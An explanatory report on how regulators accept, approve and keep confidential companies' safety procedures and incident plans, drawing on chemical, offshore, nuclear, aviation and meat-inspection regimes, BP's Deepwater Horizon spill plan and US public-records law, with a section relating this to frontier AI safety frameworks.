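# How regulators review companies' safety procedures and incident plans in confidence

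## Who writes safety procedures and who gets to read them

A safety procedure is a company's written account of how it finds, limits and monitors the dangers of its product or plant. In chemicals, food processing, nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, the company writes its own procedure. A regulator, a government agency with legal powers over the industry, then decides whether it is good enough, sometimes before work starts and sometimes long after. Much of what the regulator reads stays unpublished because it would reveal to competitors how the plant works or to attackers where to strike. Since 2025, lawmakers in several places have required developers of the most capable AI models to write similar procedures, which has reopened an old argument about who may read them.

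### Why regulators let companies write their own procedures

The state can instead write detailed rules, such as how thick a tank's wall must be or how often a fitter must change a valve. Anyone can read these rules, and an inspector can easily check whether a company has followed them. But somebody in government has to know the right requirements for every plant in advance.

In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, then looked at American companies that made or used the gas and found that its own general standards did not specifically cover the hazards of chemical processes (OSHA, 1992). The rule that followed, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, leaves most engineering decisions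 to the employer. The employer must analyse what could go wrong in each process, using a recognised method of its choice, and update the analysis at least every five years. It must also write operating procedures for every phase from first start-up to emergency shutdown, and certify once a year that they are current.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. They classify rules by whether the state intervenes in a company's planning, its actions or the results of those actions. The state can require a specific action, such as installing a filter, or it can limit a result, such as the amount of mercury in the water, and let the company choose how to meet the limit. Under management-based regulation, the state intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the company to study its own hazards and write its own rules for controlling them.

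American meat inspection shows how a regulator comes to require companies to write their own safety procedures. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that works poorly for finding bacteria. Laboratory tests can find bacteria, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. This made limits on bacteria in the finished meat hard to enforce on their own, and plants differed too much for one set of instructions. In 1996 the department told each plant to work out where contamination could enter, set a limit at every point where staff could control it, and write down how they would check the limit and what they would do when a reading exceeded it.

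Coglianese and Lazer argue from cases like this that a regulator can set limits on results where it can measure them cheaply, and can prescribe technology where companies are similar and their technology changes little. Requiring companies to plan makes most sense, they argue, where neither condition holds. OSHA's chemical rule is a clear example because it covers more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical firms to public wastewater plants, and no laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals.

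The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) explains that catastrophes often result from interactions between conditions at a particular site, which the regulator has no way of knowing about. The expert committee behind the report studied pipelines and offshore oil in four countries. It cautioned that major accidents are so rare that it may never be possible to prove that requiring companies to plan reduces them, and that the approach depends on a regulator able to audit and enforce. It also found that most regulators combine planning requirements with detailed rules, as the meat inspectors did when they kept limits for *Salmonella* alongside the new plans.

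This approach relies on the company knowing its plant better than any inspector does, and it can fail for the same reason, because the company also knows which hazards an inspector would miss. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose a company thinks a study of its own plant has a one-in-ten chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, and the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that the study finds something that helps only the public, and on which the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and a company with a free choice will not do the study. A regulator who enforces companies' plans therefore has to require the planning too, and has to see enough of the data behind a plan to judge it independently.

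### Procedure, plan and report

People who argue about secrecy in this field often mean different documents. The example of a hypothetical factory that freezes peas can help distinguish these documents. Its freezers run on ammonia, a gas that burns the lungs.

The factory's safety procedure requires staff to test the gas detectors on the first Monday of each month, never to open a pipe alone, and to keep the pressure in the main vessel below a stated limit.

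A company's incident plan sets out who does what when something goes wrong. For example, if a detector goes off, the shift supervisor closes two named valves, the receptionist rings the fire brigade and the school across the road, and everyone else walks to whichever gate is upwind.

One night in March a seal fails and forty kilograms of ammonia escape. The safety manager writes in the incident report that the alarm went off at ten past two, and that the supervisor needed eleven minutes to close the second valve because its label had worn away. The manager also writes that nobody rang the school because the receptionist does not work nights.

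The incident plan is part of the company's procedures in the broad sense, but it should have its own name because outsiders have to act on it. The incident report records what has already happened, and it is the best evidence about the other two documents. For example, a worn label mentioned in a report points to a gap in the procedure, and an absent receptionist points to a gap in the plan. If the law only requires companies to report accidents, the regulator doesn't see the plan until after it has failed.

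American chemical regulation separates the documents in much the same way. OSHA's *Process Safety Management* (2000), a booklet for employers, has separate headings for operating procedures, incident investigation and emergency planning. According to the compliance site EHSO's summary of the rule, the employer must keep the written report of an investigation for five years and have an emergency action plan. One overlap is emergency shutdown, whose steps belong to the operating procedures and not to the emergency plan.

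### The possible readers

Company staff come first, because safety procedures can't protect people if the workers on shift haven't seen them. Under OSHA's chemical rule, employees and their representatives have a right to see the hazard analyses and the other information that the rule requires the employer to compile. Outside contractors get less information, but the employer must tell them about the known dangers of the job and explain the parts of the emergency plan that apply to them.

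The next reader is the regulator, which may receive a copy or have its inspectors read the document at the plant and leave it there. The regulator is followed by the independent reviewer, a person or body outside both the company and the regulator with access to check the company's claims. In Massachusetts, for example, a state-authorised planner has to certify each company's plan for cutting its use of toxic chemicals. This saves government inspectors time, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that a reviewer whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it.

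Emergency services need the incident plan and little else. A fire crew going to the pea factory needs to know where the ammonia is, which valves shut it off and which road to take, but doesn't need to know the freezing temperatures the factory uses to make the peas taste good.

Those temperatures would interest a competitor, and competitors read whatever the company publishes and whatever they can get from the government. The law addresses this problem through the concept of a trade secret, which is roughly information that gives its owner an advantage over competitors who do not know it. The legal tests vary from one statute to another.

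Legislators and courts generally read a safety procedure only after an accident or during a dispute, and they can usually compel someone to hand it over. Legislators also have auditors who can read procedures for them. Much of what outsiders know about the safety plans of American meat plants comes from the General Accounting Office, as Congress's audit body was then called, which examined the Department of Agriculture's programme in 2002.

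The last and widest group is the public, which includes neighbours, customers, journalists and academic researchers. Competitors and would-be saboteurs can also read anything a company publishes for its neighbours.

Safety procedures have many possible readers, so anyone who calls a company "transparent" needs to say to whom. The pea factory may show its procedures to the fire brigade but not to the town. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, raise the same point about AI companies' test results and leave open whether the results should go to "just the regulators or to the entire public".

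### Published is not the same as tested

It is easy to confuse whether the public can see a safety procedure with whether anyone competent has tested it. Testing here means that a person with the right training and the power to object has compared the document with the plant. A public procedure may be tested or untested, and so may a confidential one, as four invented companies illustrate.

A safety procedure can be both public and tested, as when a ferry company posts its evacuation procedure online and a marine inspector times the crew carrying it out with two hundred volunteers.

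Suppose a warehouse that stores swimming-pool chemicals publishes its eighty-page safety manual, and the regulator files its copy without reading it. The procedure in chapter six relies on a sprinkler pump that the company sold two years ago, but people who read the manual online can't tell that the pump is gone.

A vaccine laboratory may keep its safety procedures unpublished and still have inspectors test them. For example, two inspectors who once ran such laboratories might spend three weeks on site, stage a spill without warning, and withhold permission to operate until the staff have rewritten the airlock instructions.

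A battery-storage firm keeps its safety procedure in a safe. It sends the regulator a letter confirming that the procedure exists, but nobody outside the firm has read any of it.

Among real programmes, the Massachusetts toxics law comes closest to the vaccine laboratory example. The state treats companies' plans as proprietary and keeps them from the public, and an authorised planner certifies each one. The law requires companies only to make a plan, not to follow it. Even so, in one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. The state partly credits the law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s. However, several neighbouring states without a comparable law also did better than the national average, so the law's own effect is hard to determine.

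The meat plants show that a regulator can have access to a company's plan, and staff in the building, without having tested the plan. Government inspectors were in these plants continuously, but they could judge only whether staff were carrying out the written plan, and lacked the expertise to judge whether it was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices told the congressional auditors that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 of those cases the company's hazard analysis was incomplete. The sample was slightly under 1% of all plants, so the exact rate may not hold for the rest. *Salmonella* in meat also fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the programme began, so the plans may have done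 some good even with nobody checking them.

### Public records laws and redaction

A regulator can release a company's document to the public without the company's consent. Public records laws let anyone request documents that a public body holds, with listed exemptions. In the US, the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, and the states have their own laws. If a company sends its procedure to an agency covered by such a law, a journalist or rival can request it, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. Often the agency releases only part of the document and redacts the exempt passages by blacking them out. Companies also redact documents before publishing them. Only someone who has seen the full page can tell whether a black bar covers a valve setting or an admission that the valve sticks.

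### Why the question now arises for AI

A frontier AI framework is the AI industry's version of a safety procedure. In it, a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from them, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. California and New York both enacted laws in 2025 that require one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments to June 2026, compared nine state bills, international codes and voluntary schemes. All nine called for developers to write and publish a framework, though developers may redact or summarise the text to protect sensitive commercial information.

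Lawmakers have turned to company-written procedures for AI for reasons familiar from chemical regulation. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems are too varied, and change too quickly, for fixed rules to work as the main safeguard. They add that without audits, some companies will "go through the motions" and treat their plans as paperwork.

CSIS found that AI laws do not agree on whether an outside evaluator should have to check a developer's work. California asks developers only to disclose whether they used one, while a bill that Illinois recently approved makes it compulsory. When California wrote its law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had already called for developers to publish information about their systems and, as a further step, for ways to verify their safety claims independently. The report, written at the governor's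 request, described the industry as systemically opaque in key areas.

The federal government has meanwhile sought to examine AI models themselves before release. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered a government review of the most capable models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests such models, now has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate new models before the public can use them.

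## What it means for a regulator to accept a company's procedure

Laws differ in how closely officials must examine a company's safety procedure. In some industries, the company keeps the procedure and no official has to read it. In others, a regulator reads it before work starts, and the company commits an offence if it later departs from it. The table distinguishes six arrangements, but statutes use the terms for them loosely, and one document can fall under two arrangements at once.

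| Arrangement | What the regulator reads | What it can refuse | Who answers if the document proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a procedure | Nothing, until an inspection or an accident | Nothing in advance, though it can penalise a missing or poor procedure later | The company |
| Duty to file it | As much or as little as it chooses | Only a missing or incomplete filing | The company |
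| No objection within a set time | Whatever it can get through before the deadline | The start of work, if it objects in time | The company, since silence is not a finding that the document is right |
| Acceptance | The whole document, against set criteria | Permission to start or continue | The company for the document, the regulator for its judgement that the document was adequate |
| Approval | The document, often down to particular limits and figures | The content itself, and later changes to it | The company for its operations, the regulator for having agreed to the content |
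| Licence condition | The document at licensing, and afterwards the company's conduct | The licence, or its continuation | The company, which breaks the law by departing from the document even if nobody is hurt |

OSHA's rule for chemical plants mostly requires employers to have documents. The employer keeps its hazard analysis at the plant, and OSHA learns how good the analysis is when an inspector visits or a chemical leaks.

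Aircraft repair shops in the United States must notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when they revise their manuals. AviationPros' *Tacit Understanding* explains that the rule does not require them to wait for the agency to accept a revision before using it, and an inspector cannot insist that they wait. The repair shops' trade association offers a model letter that gives the FAA 30 days to comment before the company goes ahead. This resembles a no-objection rule, except that the company sets the deadline.

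British law has a no-objection rule for offshore wells. The operator must notify the regulator at least 21 days before it starts drilling, and may then start unless the regulator objects. If the regulator doesn't respond, an outsider can't tell whether an engineer studied the notification.

Acceptance requires the regulator to make a decision, so a company cannot treat silence as acceptance. *Permissioning and licensing*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists acceptance alongside consents and licences as a form of permission that certain work needs before it can start or continue. HSE uses these regimes only for activities of significant hazard or public concern, such as those that could kill many people at once. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, has no acceptance step.

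### The offshore safety case

In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator or owner of every offshore installation prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different minister and, as Barrell (1992) describes, set up an Offshore Safety Division within HSE in April 1991 to carry out Cullen's recommendations. The first safety case regulations followed in 1992, and the government replaced them in 2005 and again in 2015.

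The process begins during design, when the operator of a planned production platform sends HSE a design notification. HSE replies with comments or states that it has none, but it does not accept or reject the design at this stage. The comments warn the operator about problems that could prevent HSE from accepting the safety case later, when changing the design would cost much more.

The operator must submit the safety case at least six months before production starts or, for a mobile drilling rig, at least three months before the rig moves into position. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, published in 2006, sets out 36 principles for judging safety cases. The operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and taken or planned measures to control them. It must also show that its management system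 is adequate, that it has arrangements for auditing itself, and that it can supervise its contractors. HSE expects to see which further safety measures the operator considered, what each would have gained, and whether each was reasonably practicable. Five of the principles concern emergency response and rescue, so HSE assesses the incident plan as part of the safety case.

During the assessment, HSE's specialists raise issues and the operator responds. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2022) tells the staff managing the case to consider postponing the decision if a response is late or inadequate. HSE can also require more information or changes to the document before it decides.

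HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance the agency wrote for its inspectors, describes acceptance as a professional judgement that the safety case contains the required information and a reasoned argument for health and safety. Acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". HSE interprets the operator's duty to "demonstrate" as a duty to show rather than prove, and tells inspectors to use professional judgement "rather than extensive scrutiny". It decides on the basis of the safety case and the operator's clarifications, which it does not verify as part of the decision. For this reason, it treats a deliberately misleading safety case as a serious contravention.

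The operator must set up a scheme under which an independent verifier, rather than HSE, examines and tests the equipment that safety depends on, from the design stage until the installation leaves the site. The legal duties fall on the operator, not the verifier. HSE can inspect how well the scheme works, and its inspectors also visit installations after acceptance.

Once a regulator accepts a company's procedure, the company must follow it. Regulation 28 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires the operator to follow any procedures in its current safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. A company facing prosecution has a defence if following the procedure was not in the best interests of safety in the particular circumstances, which protects a crew that has to improvise.

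The operator must review the whole safety case at least every five years and send HSE a summary of the result. A major change to the document takes effect only once HSE has accepted it. HSE can also order a revision, giving its reasons, and can suspend the safety case if the operator's revision is not good enough. The installation cannot operate during the suspension.

### Nuclear emergency plans

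The operator of a nuclear power station can't close a motorway or evacuate a town, so American regulators have to judge at least two sets of incident plans for each site, the company's own and those of the state and local governments around it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, President Carter put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of emergency planning outside nuclear sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, remained responsible for judging the company's plan.

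For most large reactors, the planning covers a zone within about 10 miles of the plant, where a radioactive plume could directly expose people, and a larger zone within about 50 miles, where contamination could reach food and water.

The NRC and FEMA use the same 16 planning standards, which appear in the NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.47 and in FEMA's matching regulation. The standards cover, for example, who takes charge on each shift, how the plant classifies an emergency, how officials will warn the public, and where contaminated casualties will go. Their *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019) breaks the standards into detailed criteria. These criteria are public, so a company or a county knows in advance what a reviewer will look for.

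FEMA judges whether the state and local plans are adequate and whether the authorities can carry them out, so its review goes beyond the text. According to its memorandum of understanding with the NRC (reproduced on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules), FEMA considers training, staffing levels, qualifications and equipment, as well as the upkeep of the procedures. The NRC judges the company's plan on the same two points.

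The NRC then combines the results into one finding. The rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires the plans to provide "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Without this finding, the NRC cannot issue a full operating licence, although a company may load fuel and run the reactor at up to 5% of its rated power before the agencies have judged the plans for the surrounding area. If an opponent challenges the plans at a licensing hearing, FEMA's finding is a rebuttable presumption, meaning it stands unless somebody produces evidence to overturn it.

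"Reasonable assurance" is a judgement about preparedness, not a guarantee that nobody will be harmed. Preparedness declines as staff leave and sirens rust, so the agencies require exercises in which the plant and the surrounding authorities act out an accident while federal evaluators watch. The company's right to keep its licence depends on some of these exercises. The licence also requires the company to follow its emergency plan and keep it effective. Nuclear regulators therefore judge the document and repeatedly test the people who have to use it.

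The NRC's *10 C.F.R. § 53.855*, part of a newer set of reactor rules, lets a company meet either the 16 standards or an alternative set of requirements. The agency must still find reasonable assurance before it issues an initial operating licence.

### Accepted and approved manuals in aviation

The FAA has had to explain to its own inspectors what "accepted" means. AviationPros' *From The FAA* quotes the agency's definitions of three similar phrases. A company can use something "acceptable to" the FAA without a specific review beforehand, but it must submit an item "accepted by" the FAA for review before using it. "Approved" is a separate and more formal status.

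Shackelford's *"Acceptable To" or "Accepted By"*, a law firm's explanation, lists four conditions for acceptance: the company has submitted the item, the item meets the FAA's criteria, the FAA has no objection, and the FAA has told the company so. Handing a manual to an official is not enough, and the FAA's *N 8900.444*, a notice to inspectors, states that acceptance is more than receipt.

The notice also covers a company that starts using a procedure without submitting it as required. The company may have broken its duty to submit the procedure, but the FAA cannot conclude from this alone that the procedure was unacceptable. An inspector has to analyse the procedure separately. A good procedure may therefore lack acceptance only because the company did not submit it.

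An airplane flight manual needs the FAA's approval, not just its acceptance. The manual contains the aircraft's operating limitations, including those on weight and balance, which are legally part of the type certificate, the FAA's approval of the aircraft's design. FAA's *N 8900.287* explains that only the agency's Aircraft Certification Service can approve the manual. That office has engineers, and the decision goes to them because an airline that rewrites a limit in effect changes the certified design. The inspector who oversees an airline from day to day cannot accept another manual that goes beyond those limitations. Pilots must also have the current approved version on board.

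Approval carries more legal weight than acceptance, but it does not guarantee a closer reading of the document. FAA guidance has inspectors use the same five-phase process for both, and they can refuse either. The FAA's own staff may also not have done all the checking. When the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

### What the approval of BP's spill plan established

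On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The year before, the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's incident plan for such an event.

BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) covered the company's operations across the Gulf. BP first issued it in December 2000 and last revised it on 30 June 2009. It was 582 pages long, and a separate plan for the Deepwater Horizon site was 52 pages. The copyright line lists The Response Group, an outside contractor.

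Journalists and campaigners read BP's plan in the weeks after the blowout. It named Peter Lutz, a professor who had died in 2005, as a national wildlife expert. It also listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live near the Gulf. An Associated Press analysis, carried by HeraldNet as *BP’s spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows*, also found wrong telephone numbers for marine life specialists at Texas A&M University. The numbers for the Louisiana and Florida offices that handle stranded marine mammals no longer worked. Mother Jones (2010) reported that one web address in the plan led to a Japanese home-shopping site.

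The plan's mention of walruses made headlines but did not make the spill any worse. The more serious defect was that BP had included nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, as the environmental group PEER pointed out in a press release, *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* The plan also didn't cover how to track oil spreading below the surface, HuffPost reported in *BP's Response Plan Was A Joke, Group Charges*. PEER inferred from the errors that no regulator had seriously read the plan. That is a guess about what happened inside the agency, though a careful reader who knew the Gulf would very likely have noticed the walruses.

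BP's worst-case figure was high enough, but its predictions of what would follow a blowout were too optimistic. For an exploratory well, it assumed a blowout of 250,000 barrels a day, several times the rate at which the real well flowed. Landman recounts in *BP's Government-Approved, Fake Spill Response Plan* that in BP's scenarios, beaches stayed clean and fish, birds and marine mammals escaped serious harm. BP claimed that its contractors' vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. In the actual spill, skimming vessels collected about 3% of the oil.

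The approval established that BP had a plan and that an official had agreed it met the agency's requirements, but not that the experts named in it were alive or that the ships could collect the oil. A clerk could have found the first kind of error by telephone in an afternoon, while finding the second required an exercise at sea or an engineer willing to challenge the company's calculations. On paper, BP's plan had a stronger endorsement than a British safety case because the agency had approved it, but approval doesn't show who read the plan or what they tried to check.

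The same failure could happen under an acceptance regime. HSE's assessors judge a safety case largely from what the operator has written, so they too could miss a disconnected number in an otherwise persuasive document. A nuclear exercise is more likely to catch it, because somebody has to call the number. British rules now go further on oil spills by requiring offshore operators to estimate in their safety cases how effective their spill response would be.

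The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in January 2011 that the failure extended beyond BP. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had submitted almost identical plans for the Gulf, and three of those also mentioned walruses. The commission recommended that the Coast Guard, the Environmental Protection Agency and the government's ocean scientists also review and approve such plans, and that the public be able to comment before approval. The Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had also collected the government's income from the companies it regulated. A new safety bureau took over review of the spill plans.

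### Are safety cases paper exercises?

BP's plan was not a safety case, but critics fear that safety cases can also become long documents that satisfy an official and change nothing on the rig. The best-known critic, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, because that is how they find hazards they had not thought of.

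The strongest example for her argument is a military accident. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. They missed the design flaws that the work should have exposed. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites his finding of a "culture of paper safety" as an example of staff writing elaborate arguments for safety while doing little to achieve it.

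The Nimrod case is better evidence of how organisations write safety cases than of how regulators accept them, because the ministry both operated the aircraft and signed off the safety case, and no outside regulator had to approve it. The government created a separate military aviation authority afterwards. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would start from the dangers.

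Offshore safety cases have had similar faults. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, an article on the early years of the British regime, reported that different people, including consultants, often wrote different parts of a safety case, so many cases did not connect the hazards the company had found with the improvements it planned.

Defenders of safety cases have disputed both Leveson's facts and her argument in principle. She wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Even if she is right, the higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules. A fair test would compare offshore fields where the law requires safety cases with similar fields where it does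 not. The Deepwater Horizon sank in American waters, where the law did not require safety cases.

The argument in principle for safety cases is that certification always depends on some argument, whether or not anyone writes it down. Rushby observes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that when a regulator certifies a product against a standard, the committee that drafted the standard usually hasn't recorded why it makes the product safe. A company with a safety case has to state its reasoning for its own system, so a reviewer can find a weak step and object. This answers Leveson only if the reviewer looks for the weak step, which is hard to reconcile with HSE's advice to avoid extensive scrutiny.

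There is some evidence for both views. The head of HSE's offshore division wrote in the 2006 assessment principles that the safety case regime had played a significant part in reducing incidents, but he was judging his own agency's work and gave no comparison with other countries. In 2019 HSE surveyed and interviewed companies, workers' safety representatives and its own inspectors for *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019). Most participants agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore, but the industry had helped to design the system, and opinions are weaker evidence than accident data. Participants also complained that safety cases kept growing and were becoming harder to use, as Haddon-Cave had warned. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, concluded in 2020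 that there was "little empirical evidence" of the benefits of safety cases, but also called the objections plausible.

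## What the law allows a company to keep secret

If inspectors read a safety procedure at the plant and leave it there, public records laws generally do not cover it, because the agency has no copy to release. Once the agency holds a copy, the company needs a legal ground for keeping it secret. American law has four main grounds: a passage is a trade secret, it is other confidential commercial information, it could help an attacker, or the company submitted it voluntarily.

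### Trade secrets and other commercial information

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that came from outside the government and is privileged or confidential. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, courts once treated almost anything that gave a company an advantage over competitors as a trade secret. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed the term to a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its products and that took innovation or substantial effort to develop.

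Drug formulas and technical blueprints meet this definition. In 2001 the same court ruled that information about an airbag's features and performance did not, because it described the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it. Most of an incident plan would not qualify either, since an evacuation route, for example, plays no part in making anything. Most states define trade secrets more broadly, as information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The same passage can therefore be a trade secret under state law but not under the federal act.

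Most disputes over Exemption 4 concern the wider category of commercial information. Courts interpret "commercial" broadly, but they do not treat all information about a company as commercial. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that records of medical emergencies on airline flights were not commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur in flight. Another court held that a threat to a company's reputation does not make information commercial.

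Judges have disagreed about whether descriptions of compliance programmes count as commercial information. These programmes are a company's internal arrangements for obeying the law, and they resemble safety procedures. In 2018 a court in Washington treated a description of one company's programme as commercial. In 2021 a court in New York declined to do the same for Volkswagen's, because the government had not shown that the description was closely connected to matters such as sales figures. A company therefore can't assume the exemption covers its incident plan just because a business wrote it.

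The exemption also covers only information from outside the government. It normally does not cover an inspector's own analysis of a procedure, unless the analysis repeats what the company supplied or would let a reader reconstruct it. A court found that the FAA's comments on Boeing's 737 MAX documents fell within this exception.

### Information that would help an attacker

A guard rota at a nuclear plant may have no value to a competitor and a great deal to a saboteur. Congress has created separate categories for such information, and four of them matter most for dangerous industries:

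- Safeguards Information, in nuclear power, covers the details of how a plant protects its reactors and nuclear material against theft and sabotage.
- Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information covers the security assessments and plans that high-risk chemical plants sent to the Department of Homeland Security under a programme whose legal authority expired in July 2023.
- Sensitive Security Information, in transport, covers such things as airport security programmes, passenger screening methods and assessments of weak points.
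- Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information covers engineering details of power grids, pipelines and dams that would be useful in planning an attack.

These categories protect the public rather than the company's profits, so a company cannot waive them as it can a trade secret. They can also be used to hide embarrassing facts, so for transport Congress has barred officials from using the Sensitive Security Information label to conceal a violation of the law or an administrative error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition.

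An incident plan can contain security information without being secret as a whole. A chemical plant's plan, for example, might include the code for the control room door, which would mainly help intruders, along with the location of the assembly point, which is useful to staff and neighbours.

### Information that a company volunteers

Companies sometimes give regulators documents that no law requires them to produce. The argument for keeping them secret is that a company can stop sending them if it fears publication. Congress applied this reasoning in 2002, when it exempted information about critical infrastructure from public records laws if a company volunteers it to the Department of Homeland Security for security purposes and asks for protection.

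Regulators might lose information such as frank reports about near misses if companies expect it to be disclosed. This argument for confidentiality is much weaker for a safety procedure that a company must file before it can operate, because the company cannot withhold it without giving up the activity.

### The duty to release the rest

When only part of a document is exempt, the federal act requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part, and normally to mark how much it has deleted and under which exemption. California's law imposes the same duty. An agency may withhold non-exempt words if they are so mixed with exempt ones that separating them would leave only meaningless fragments.

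If one page of a plan gives a secret reaction temperature and the duty manager's telephone number, the agency should black out the temperature and release the number. In practice the company usually proposes the redactions, because it knows which figures matter to its rivals. The agency has to check them, which takes time and some understanding of the industry.

### How the federal test changed

Exemption 4 does not define "confidential", and American courts have changed its meaning twice. According to *More “Substantial Harm” Than Good* (Kirtley et al., 2020), the first leading case, National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton, began when a conservation group asked the National Park Service for records of the businesses that ran concessions in the parks. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit ruled that commercial information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government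 to obtain necessary information in future, or would cause substantial harm to the competitive position of the company that supplied it. Later courts also protected information whose release would make a government programme less effective.

When the law required a company to file a safety procedure, disputes over keeping it secret were usually about competitive harm. The government could seldom claim that publication would deprive it of information in the future, because it could compel the next company to file too. To keep a passage secret, someone had to explain how a competitor could use it.

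The second case came from the nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they review one another's plants. INPO voluntarily gave safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent, according to Cowen, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) notes that the reports drew on candid comments from plant employees. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for the reports and sued when it refused.

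In 1992 the D.C. Circuit kept the National Parks test for information that companies had to provide, but set an easier one for information they volunteered. An agency could withhold volunteered commercial information if the company would not customarily release it to the public, and no longer had to show that disclosure would cause harm.

The campaigners objected that agencies could collude with companies by asking for documents that the agencies had the power to demand. The court replied that the act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. The court may have read the statute correctly, but its ruling meant that what the public saw could depend on whether a regulator requested documents or ordered a company to hand them over.

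Congress's auditors had already found a drawback for the public in this arrangement. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991) reported that about 12 times in two years, the NRC had not issued its own notice about a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. Plant operators still received the warning, but the public could not read INPO's reports as it could the NRC's notices.

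The Supreme Court replaced the National Parks test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments over five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted harm to the shops too speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade group took over the case.

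The Supreme Court sided with the grocers. It held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret, and that the statute does not require substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, because the Department of Agriculture had clearly given one.

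A company now has to prove that it treats the document as confidential. Courts look at whether it limits which staff can see the document, marks the pages, requires confidentiality agreements and has already published the same facts. In one case, a judge refused to protect street addresses that the businesses had put on their own websites.

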